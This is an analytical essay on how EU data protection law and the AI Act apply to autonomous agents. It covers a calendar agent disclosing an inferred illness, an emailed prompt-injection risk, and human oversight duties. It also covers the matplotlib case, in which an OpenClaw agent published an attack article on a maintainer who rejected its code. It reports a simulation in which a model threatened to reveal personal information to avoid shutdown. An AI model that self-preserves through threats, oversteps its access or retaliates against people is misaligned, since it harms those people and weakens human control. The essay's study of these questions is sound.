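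Consent depends even more on timing. When she connected her mailbox, she may have ticked a box that allowed the agent to read it. That was hardly specific and informed consent to inferring an illness and reporting it to a taxi company, since neither she nor the software company knew the agent would do that. Asking her just before the booking could obtain valid consent, because the agent can then show her the actual data and recipient. She would also have seen the mistake about her health. But asking before every disclosure restores the checkpoint that the agent was supposed to remove, and a customer who receives dozens of requests may approve them without reading. The ICO adds that explicit consent works only if people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that doesn't use sensitive data.

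The agent may also receive such a request. The booking platform may ask for permission to use customers' details for marketing, and an agent trying to complete the booking may simply accept. The AEPD lists among its concerns that an agent might give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf. The GDPR defines consent as an indication of the person's own wishes, and a click the user did not know about is weak evidence of her wishes. The platform has to be able to prove consent, so it would be unwise to rely on that click.

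### Erasure after the booking

When the woman discovers the bookings, she asks everyone involved to delete the claim that she has kidney disease. The software company can remove the entry from the agent's memory, but the claim may remain in summaries, activity logs and backups. The AEPD expects controllers to design memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights over the data in them. A company that waits until the first request to do this may be unable to find every copy.

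The GDPR also requires the company to notify the recipients unless that is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. To do so, it needs a record of what the agent sent to whom. The platform and the taxi company may have to keep the payment record for tax purposes, but they can then delete the note about her health, although the driver may still remember it.

Some effects of an agent's use of personal data leave no record linking them to that data. If the agent had also moved a work meeting because it expected her to be tired, deleting the words "kidney disease" would not move the meeting back. Erasure may become harder where personal data have influenced an agent's evolving decisions, according to *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, the University of Exeter's summary of a study by the legal scholar Ana Beduschi. In the calendar example, the companies can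 partly meet the duty to delete records after the event, but erasure does not reverse the disclosure or its consequences.

### Design choices and automated decisions

Article 25 fits agents better than most of the GDPR because it applies both when the controller decides how to process data and during the processing itself. The AEPD describes four degrees of autonomy a controller can choose from. The agent may propose actions that a person carries out, work jointly with a person, act after consulting a person or getting approval, or act while a person observes. The software company could let the agent add calendar entries by itself but only propose taxi bookings, without having to predict what messages the customer's mailbox will contain.

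The AEPD also recommends the Rule of 2, a minimum safeguard from computer security. Under this rule, an agent should not combine all three of these: processing material from untrusted sources, access to sensitive information, and the power to act automatically. The calendar agent breaks the rule because anyone can send it an email, it can read medical letters, and it makes bookings and writes to companies without approval. An attacker could therefore email it instructions to forward the hospital letter to a stranger. The software company can remove any one of the three, and requiring approval for outgoing messages would probably inconvenience the user least.

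Reed and colleagues argue that a controller cannot satisfy Article 25 with a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions later, and must use technical means to restrict what the agent can process. This is persuasive for an agent that discloses health data within seconds. But Article 25 binds only controllers. The GDPR's preamble merely encourages software producers to take data protection into account, so the volunteers who develop an open-source agent that someone runs at home may have no duty under Article 25.

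Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. To identify the latter, the AEPD looks for a significant effect on someone's circumstances or choices, a lasting impact, or exclusion and discrimination. An unwanted taxi booking does not reach that level. The AEPD accepts that an email sent by an agent can harm confidentiality without falling under Article 22, and it advises controllers to plan how to reverse certain actions.

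The article would apply if the taxi company's software refused her as a customer because of her supposed illness. The company would then need one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent, and would have to let her contest the refusal and obtain human intervention. The UK has since relaxed its version of the article but keeps tighter conditions for decisions based on health data. Both versions depend on there being an identifiable decision, but an agent may do harm through a series of small steps, none of which looks important enough to be covered.

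### Automation as an excuse

Commentators often cite two enforcement cases for the principle that a controller cannot blame its software. The decisions support that principle less directly than Reed and colleagues suggest.

Clearview AI, a US company, uses software to copy photographs of faces from the public internet, convert each face into a set of numbers and store the results in a searchable database. It sells access to law enforcement and national security clients. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7,552,800 on the basis that it was the controller of UK residents' data. Reed and colleagues describe this fine, and action by the French, Italian and Greek authorities, as a finding that Clearview, not the algorithm, was responsible for the automatic scraping.

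The main issue in the UK litigation has been jurisdiction. Clearview argued that the GDPR did not apply to a foreign company serving foreign security and law enforcement clients, and in 2023 a lower tribunal held that the ICO had no power to act. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Its judgment also addressed automation. The GDPR covers foreign companies whose processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour, and Clearview argued that harvesting and sorting pictures was not monitoring unless someone analysed or used them further. The Upper Tribunal held that monitoring does not require human involvement, accepting a comparison with a hotel lobby camera, which monitors guests even if nobody watches the recording.

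A company therefore cannot avoid the law by using software to do the monitoring. But the tribunal did not decide whether Clearview had broken the rules, and sent that question back to the lower tribunal. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that Clearview received permission in December 2025 to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction.

In the Dutch case, the tax administration used a self-learning model from 2013 to estimate the risk that an application for childcare benefits was incorrect. The model scored every application each month, and staff manually reviewed the 100 with the highest scores. From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister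 a total of €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data. It found the practice discriminatory and the indicator unnecessary, since the model could have used a more precise one that took account of residence rights. Staff review did not cure the breach, because the model had already discriminated in selecting applicants for review.

According to Reed and colleagues, the tax administration argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. According to the 2021 decision, however, the minister had accepted the facts and the breaches in September 2020 and said that they should never have happened. The tax administration may have made the argument elsewhere, but the fine did not depend on rejecting it. The tax administration itself had included the indicator in the model because of findings from earlier inspections. Ministerie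 van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the authority asked the tax administration to plan tests of its selection instruments against Article 22 and other rules.

In both cases, the software did roughly what its owner had set it up to do, unlike the calendar agent, which departed from its owner's wishes when it told a taxi company about an illness. The definition of a controller supports the principle better than these cases do, because it depends on who determines the purposes and means of processing, not on who carries out each step. The ICO applies this to agents, saying that organisations remain responsible even if they try to blame an agent for errors. The AEPD warns against the opposite temptation to blame the employee who supervised the agent for faults in the system's design.

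In December 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice held that authorities may fine a controller only if its breach was intentional or negligent, though its managers need not have known about it. What a company could have foreseen therefore matters again when an authority decides whether to fine it. The software company would struggle to argue that a leak of medical details from a connected mailbox was unforeseeable. It would have a better defence if it had tightly limited and carefully tested the agent, which then found a route that no competent engineer had expected. Even then, an authority could order the company to stop.

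### Controls while the agent runs

In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, argues that developers should turn existing rights into controls that operate while the agent runs, and that agents need no new theory of privacy. The central proposal is a gate that checks data before it leaves the system. Navaie also wants memory to be optional, limited in time and visible to the user, with deletions applied to every copy. Safeguards should become stricter as the stakes rise, from read-only access for simple tasks to human review before serious actions. A log should record the purpose, legal basis and recipients for each step.

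In the calendar example, the agent would ask to send the taxi company a name, an address, appointment times and a note about kidney disease. The gate would look for a rule covering that purpose and that recipient. If the software company had written rules only for calendar entries, the gate would find none and block the message. If there were a rule for travel bookings, the gate might allow addresses and times, delete the diagnosis and block any field the rule did not mention, so the taxi company could send a car without learning why she needed it. The gate would also check whether the data were going to a permitted region and record the result.

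The gate deals with disclosure, but it acts too late to prevent the inference, which would remain in the agent's memory. It also checks labelled fields more easily than meaning. A destination that reads "Renal Unit, Entrance C" reveals much of the deleted diagnosis, and a free-text message to the driver could contain anything. In Navaie's sample code, the purpose is an input to the check. If the language model supplies that purpose, it could label almost any disclosure as a travel booking. The software company would have to take the purpose from permissions the user had granted and avoid free text where possible.

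Navaie acknowledges that checks slow the agent down, logs need storage, and human review needs staff. When a gate breaks, it either blocks everything, including legitimate work, or lets everything through, including violations. The paper is an opinion piece about a hypothetical AI travel agent, so it shows how such controls could work but not how often they would succeed.

In her study, Beduschi starts from a similar position but reaches a less confident conclusion. The University of Exeter quotes her as saying that agentic AI "does not render the GDPR obsolete" and that agents should not count as controllers. But she argues that data protection cannot work in isolation from wider governance, accountability and fundamental rights. As agents become more autonomous, she would rely less on a person intervening in each task and more on continuous oversight of the whole system, with the power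 to adjust or stop it. Developers would build the safeguards, and the organisations using the agents would check that these safeguards were switched on, audit the results and report incidents.

Beduschi and Navaie both want records, impact assessments and a way to stop the agent, but they differ on how much of the problem data protection can solve. Even if Navaie's gate worked perfectly and the taxi company received only times and addresses, the agent could still book three cars the woman did not need, charge them to her card and move a work meeting to make room for the journeys. Data protection law offers little help with the fares or the meeting, so Beduschi has the stronger case on scope. Navaie's proposal is more useful to an engineer who has to stop the diagnosis from leaving the mailbox. Both proposals depend on an organisation with a duty to act. If the woman runs the agent herself,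 its developers could supply the gate as a default setting, but the GDPR may not require anyone to include it or prevent her from turning it off.

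## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) regulates the AI system itself, much as product safety law regulates lifts and toys, whereas data protection law applies to an agent through the organisation that handles personal data. Article 14 obliges the makers of some systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system under its authority.

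Suppose a haulage company receives 400 job applications a week and uses an AI agent to process them. Every night a timer starts the agent, which reads the new applications, ranks them, emails rejections and books interviews. A recruitment manager sees the results in the morning.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act does not mention agents. The European Commission's official Q&A page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats them as ordinary AI systems, usually built on a general-purpose model, so the existing rules apply to them. But Article 14, on human oversight, and most of the other demanding rules cover only high-risk systems.

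A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, border control and the administration of justice. An exception covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exception, which rules out the haulage company's agent because it profiles applicants when it ranks them.

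A high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if a person checks its results. In its draft guidance, the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, according to *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the classification by splitting ranking and rejecting between two programs.

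The high-risk class leaves out many of the agents people use. An agent that writes software, pays refunds, answers email or keeps a calendar normally falls outside it, however much damage the agent could do, because Annex III lists none of these tasks. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents, which may carry few duties until somebody connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. People who use an AI system privately have no duties under the Act, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

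Agents outside the high-risk class are still regulated. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation apply to them, and since August 2026 providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other EU laws that may apply to an agent's provider, including those on cybersecurity, online platforms, data sharing and product liability. None of these gives the owner of an email agent the kind of oversight that Article 14 describes.

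### A purpose written by the seller

Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This is easy to apply to a credit-scoring model but harder to apply to a general office agent, whose provider may have no particular use in mind.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address systems that providers present as useful for almost anything. If the provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggests the opposite. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can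 give a final interpretation. But if applied as written, they would classify as high-risk many general-purpose agents whose sellers probably regard them as outside that class.

They would also make the haulage company's position depend on how the vendor marketed its agent. If the vendor advertised the agent for any office task, it was high-risk when the company bought it, so the vendor is the provider and the company is only a deployer. If the vendor clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the company changed the agent's purpose by using it on job applications, and so becomes the provider itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists creating an agent to sift CVs as one way an organisation can take on "these very significant obligations" without having developed any technology.

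In that second case, the company would need information about a product it did not build. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 requires the original provider to give a new one documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A vendor that specifies this can therefore leave the company with all the duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

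### What the provider and the employer must do

If the vendor instead sells the agent for recruitment and is the provider, it must manage the agent's risks, test it, write technical documentation, declare that it conforms to the Act, attach the CE mark and register it in an EU database before the sale. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses conformity itself, and no public authority has to approve the agent first.

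The agent must also record events automatically so that people can later trace what happened. The employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A useful log would show which application the agent opened, what score it gave, which email it sent and when. People can find an error by reading the log, but by then the applicant may already have taken another job.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". These requirements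 apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Article 26 requires the haulage company, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the agent, and suspend it if it seems to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. A rejected applicant may be entitled to a clear explanation of the agent's role in the decision.

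None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, and notes that the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again.

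A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and stay outside Article 14 until the agent's design changes significantly. The exemption may be short, since vendors of agents tend to replace the underlying language model often, and a new model would be hard to present as a minor change.

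There is still little official guidance on agents, and the Commission calls its views on them "only preliminary". EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a list of guidelines the Commission intended to write during 2026, including guidelines on the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, discussed agents as one possible subject for its future work.

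### Whether the Act fits agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes the most detailed case that the Act does not suit AI agents. The paper accepts that the Act covers agents but argues that it tacitly assumes three things about AI systems: that a provider can define a system's boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility among clearly separate roles. An agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings it is given, and these may change after the assessment.

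Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and told people it would deliver goods in person. Months later, a better-equipped version did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. An assessment at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to its performance at the newspaper. A vending machine is not a high-risk use, but a recruitment agent that passed its tests with one employer's applications could fail in a similar way with another's.

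The text of the EU AI Act allows for changes in both a system's risks and the roles of the parties responsible for it. Its definition of an AI system covers machines that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment, so it is not limited to fixed, closely supervised programs. Under Article 14, oversight should match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers must manage risks continuously and keep monitoring a system after they sell it. Under Article 25, a party that changes a system's purpose takes over the provider's duties.

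These provisions do less than they seem to. An agent can fall under the Act's definition without the Act having workable rules for it. The Act requires continued monitoring, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that regulators receive most of their information before a product reaches the market. Firms that maintain the tools an agent calls, such as a calendar service or a background-check database, may be neither providers nor deployers and so have few duties. Self-assessment adds to the uncertainty. In an appliedAI Initiative study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

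They are less convincing on the deployer's duties. In their reading, the provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer need not carry them out, since Article 26 explicitly requires only competent staff, monitoring and suspension. But the deployer must also take measures to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources to implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. That wording would be strange if implementation were optional, so the deployer probably must do what the instructions say about oversight. The extent of that duty depends on how demanding the provider chooses to make its instructions.

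Their criticism of Article 14 is more fundamental. They say it presupposes a control framework that is hard to establish for agents, because it assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. An automatic stop works only for events that somebody anticipated, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. A stop button is also less reassuring if the system can discourage people from pressing it. In an Anthropic simulation they cite, a model learned from company emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless the managers changed their minds.

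Still, Article 14 requires human oversight rather than assuming it, so once the rules apply, a provider may not lawfully sell a recruitment agent that nobody can effectively oversee. Whether this keeps such agents off the market depends on how strictly authorities interpret "effectively" and whether they check a provider's own declaration of compliance.

### Whether people can do the job

Even a perfectly designed system needs someone able to oversee it. Baum and colleagues accept that studies of older systems are discouraging. Reed and colleagues, citing experimental work on over-reliance, see a clear risk that people meant to make the final decision will rubber-stamp whatever the AI suggests. They leave it to firms to prevent this with training and procedures.

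Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence about agents in ordinary use. It analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including those in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. The study observed what people chose to do, without assigning them to conditions.

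The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

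Users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one. Once they stop approving each action, they have to watch and step in instead. Together, the two trends suggest that people changed how they supervised as they gained experience, rather than simply stopped paying attention.

These figures do not show that the new method works. Whether interrupting 9% of turns is enough depends on how many turns went wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could mean that the agent had improved, that its users had become less careful, or both. Software is also a favourable setting for oversight because programmers understand the product and can test it, whereas a recruitment manager has no test for whether the agent was right to reject a driver.

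Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that Claude also paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful because the agent may notice an ambiguity that a tired user would miss. But an overseer who relies on being asked will not hear about mistakes the agent fails to recognise.

### Approving every step and watching for exceptions

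The haulage company could make the manager approve every step. If each application takes six steps, 400 applications a week would require 2,400 approvals. At 30 seconds each, she would spend 20 hours on them and might as well read the applications herself. At three seconds each, she would finish in two hours but would have read almost nothing.

More time would not entirely solve the problem. Baum and colleagues describe a week in which the secretary agent declines a series of meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them. The head of the group takes mentoring seriously and would never have chosen that result. She could have carefully approved every refusal and still missed the pattern, because it is not visible in any single request.

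Alternatively, the manager could let the agent run and review only exceptions. This saves her time, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an exception, and patterns take time to show. Suppose the agent rejects 60% of applicants who have had a career break and 50% of equally qualified applicants who have not. She would find the difference only if she thought to compare those two groups, and she would need about 385 applicants in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Even if the groups were of equal size, that would take nearly two weeks. By then the agent would have rejected almost 40 more people with career breaks than it would have at the lower rate.

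Having a person approve every step fails because there are too many decisions and the reviewer sees each one in isolation. Monitoring for exceptions can handle the volume but finds the harm late. Combining the two helps with individual cases that are obviously serious, such as an application that mentions a disability, but does little about a slow drift across many ordinary cases.

### Setting limits before the run

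Baum and colleagues' remedy is to move most of the supervisor's work to before and after the run, which they call anticipatory oversight. The supervisor writes a "normative agenda", a documented set of instructions and limits for the agent, and revises it after reading the logs. The idea draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans a task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result.

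An agenda has four kinds of content. For the haulage company, the purpose might be to shortlist drivers who hold the right licence. The boundaries might let the agent read applications but forbid it to search social media or send rejections overnight. The manager would add considerations for cases the rules do not settle, for instance that a career break does not show whether a driver is reliable. She would also list when the agent must hand a case back to her, such as when it meets an unfamiliar foreign licence or the rejection rate jumps suddenly.

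Writing this down does not make the agent comply, so Baum and colleagues rely on three kinds of mechanism: training that makes the model responsive to the agenda, checks inside the agent's software that block certain actions, and outside controls such as restricted access and automatic alarms. The boundary on overnight emails is easy to enforce in code, but the consideration about career breaks is harder to enforce because it has to influence the model's judgement. The manager can tell whether it did only by looking at many results.

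She does not need to foresee everything, since the agenda is meant to improve with each round. But adding the line about career breaks in week three does not help the applicants whom the agent rejected in weeks one and two unless she also reopens their applications. Baum and colleagues reply that she still owes those applicants an account of what happened, even if she was not at fault, which they call strict moral answerability. This gives the rejected driver someone to question, which has some value, but less than an interview would.

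### Whether that is still Article 14

Baum and colleagues argue that their scheme is compatible with Article 14 and match the scheme's features to the abilities the article lists. The table applies that comparison to the recruitment agent.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What limits and log reviews contribute | What is still needed during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the agent and monitor it for anomalies | Logs she can compare with her own limits | Alarms that go off while harm is still preventable |
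| Stay aware of over-reliance | Fewer routine approvals to wave through | Real attention to the cases the agent hands back |
| Interpret the output | Recorded reasons for each ranking | Little, if decisions can wait until morning |
| Disregard or reverse an output | A hold on rejections overnight | Somebody who uses the hold |
| Stop the agent safely | Preset conditions that halt it | A stop control that somebody can reach at night |

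The text of the Act gives them considerable support. Article 14 refers to the period in which a system is in use. The haulage company uses its agent for months, so a limit written on Tuesday for that night's run falls within that period. The article also allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and according to the Act's preamble, a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override. Where legislators wanted people to confirm individual results, they wrote that requirement into the Act. For remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by features such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for a recruitment agent.

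Limits written in advance would not be enough, however, because the manager must also be able to override an output "in any particular situation" and to interrupt the agent. Baum and colleagues accept this and present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention. The conditions for handing cases back connect the two. A company would fail Article 14 if it wrote an excellent agenda but removed the stop button, or if it kept the button but let the agent send irrevocable rejections overnight, when nobody was awake to stop it.

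The proposal can therefore satisfy Article 14, but it changes the overseer's main work. The article's list of abilities suggests a person who looks at outputs and decides whether to accept them. Under the proposal, the overseer spends most of her time writing policy and auditing results, and handles only a few live cases. This may be better for the applicant than a manager who clicks through 2,400 approvals. But the agent decides most applications without a person considering them first, and some people will have understood "human oversight" to mean that a person would.

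In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg would similarly move oversight towards the software layer that coordinates agents and their tools. That layer would put a hold on emails or limit access, and it could apply the same limit to several agents working together. Baum and colleagues consider only one person in charge of one or more agents. They leave aside agents that negotiate with each other and organisations in which several people share oversight.

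It is also unclear who has to write the agenda. Article 14 addresses the provider and Article 26 the deployer. Baum and colleagues suggest that the provider must make it possible to set such limits, perhaps supplying defaults, while the deployer sets them. But a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, the haulage company would have a reason to keep the vendor's defaults, although the proposal depends on deployers setting their own limits.

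Baum and colleagues think the most immediate objection is that all this could produce an illusion of control. Agendas, review schedules and revision histories look like oversight, and would impress an inspector, even if nobody reads the logs. They answer that the agenda should set out reasons and not just a flat list of rules, that inspections should compare the agent's conduct over time with that agenda, and that the person in charge remains answerable whether or not she went through the formal steps. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion, but they think it makes the illusion identifiable. Looking for reasons in the agenda and real comparisons in the reviews is a stricter test than asking whether the company has named an overseer, though it works only if somebody inspects.

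Baum and colleagues think the record of deployed systems suggests that current agents do not meet the technical demands of their scheme. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet support it, companies should postpone using them. For most Annex III systems, the provider that wants to sell the agent will be the first to decide whether this is the case.

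## OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a timer

OpenClaw is the best-known of the personal agents that fall outside Article 14. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), a program called the Gateway runs continuously on the computer and connects the messaging apps and the user's tools to a language model, which may run locally or on a company's servers.

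Large companies have followed. Xataka's November 2026 article *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* reports that OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, that the project moved to an independent foundation, and that OpenAI now offers agents that work around the clock on its own servers.

### How a run starts

OpenClaw has changed how it starts runs during 2026. The version documented in April, two months after the matplotlib case described below, used a timer called the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, it sent the model a fixed text where a user's message would normally appear. The text contained instructions to read a checklist file if there was one, follow it strictly and leave alone old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needed attention, the model was to reply with a set code word, which the software removed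 so that the user saw nothing. If the checklist was empty, the software skipped the run to save the cost of calling the model. If the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do.

The project has since retired the heartbeat as a separate feature. The periodic check is now an ordinary job in a general scheduler, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Setting up the software creates and enables this job, called "Proactive check". It too runs every 30 minutes unless the provider supplies a different interval. When the job is due, the scheduler waits until the agent is idle and then starts a run in the agent's main conversation. The model receives context from that conversation, the job's prompt, the owner's standing instructions and any private notes attached to the job. It can then use its tools, message the owner or return a code that means "no reply". It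 can also rewrite the notes, which it will receive at the next run.

A run can also start when another program sends a signal or when a message reaches a Gmail inbox, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*. If an owner turns on the Gmail trigger, a stranger can start a run by sending an email.

Some jobs run in a session separate from the main conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, the model then assumes that "no one is present to clarify or approve", and its final reply should normally be finished work, not a question or a plan. If a command needs the owner's approval, the run waits for an answer. If the owner chooses "Always allow", the permission also covers later runs of that job. The agent can also create new jobs, but it cannot give them tools it lacks at the time.

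The owner keeps considerable control over scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* lists commands for viewing, editing, disabling and deleting them, and a setting that turns off the whole scheduler. But by default, a computer that has been offline catches up on missed recurring runs when it restarts. The software also keeps its history of finished runs for only seven days, while the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months.

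### What the owner decides

Four human choices lie behind a scheduled run, and the owner may have made all of them weeks earlier.

| Choice | What it settles | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the software and picking a model | That an agent exists, and which company, if any, processes its text | Everything it does afterwards |
| Granting access to accounts and tools | What the agent can reach | Which messages to open and whom to write to |
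| Writing instructions | General aims and prohibitions | How they apply to a case the owner did not think of |
| Setting the interval | When the model gets an occasion to act | Whether to act on that occasion, and how |

None of these choices determines what messages the agent sends or to whom. That depends on what the model generates during the run, from text that may include something a stranger wrote. If owners accept the defaults, even the interval and the first prompt were chosen by OpenClaw's developers.

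OpenClaw's *Standing orders* encourages owners to decide more in advance. It describes standing instructions as "permanent operating authority" and recommends that each one specify what the agent may do, what triggers it, what needs approval and when to stop and ask. This resembles the agenda that Baum and colleagues want supervisors to write. OpenClaw also advises owners to start with narrow authority and review the logs every week. If an owner skips one weekly review, part of the run history may be gone by the next. In one sample order, the owner reviews the agent's social media posts for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval to publish.

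Because standing orders are only prompts, limiting the tools available to a job is a more reliable restraint.

### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain it and review code contributions. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to Matplotlib from its account, crabby-rathbun, on the code-hosting site GitHub.

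Shambaugh closed the submission. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing the task and measuring its benefit than he would have spent writing the code. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, regardless of who wrote it.

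The agent responded by posting a link to an article on its own website. Its comment, which Willison (2026) reproduces, accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and ended with "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The article was about 1,100 words long, drew on research into Shambaugh and contained claims he disputes. The agent later published an apology but did not take the article down.

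About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its article rather than to his account or the original discussion. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the dispute in an article that attributed invented quotations to him. It retracted the article and admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotations.

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

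The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, blog frequently, and create and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. When the agent passed on the complaints, the operator told it to act more professionally.

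The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the text file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The file contained no order to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

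### How much the agent did alone

GitHub's public records show that software did most of the work. Shambaugh charted the account's activity from them and found that it acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into that period. He also argues that the research and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand.

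But the records cannot show whether somebody asked for the article. The operator could have requested it in a one-line message at any point, and no log of the operator's messages is public. The operator denies doing so, but is anonymous and has a reason to play down their part. The denial also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", though the context suggests that a "not" is missing. Willison thought the episode looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but he pointed out that an owner could easily prompt one to do the same.

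Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He supports the first explanation by noting that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. The operator's six-day wait to come forward counts against it. So does the fact that somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably did that. These estimates are the careful judgement of one person, who was also the article's target.

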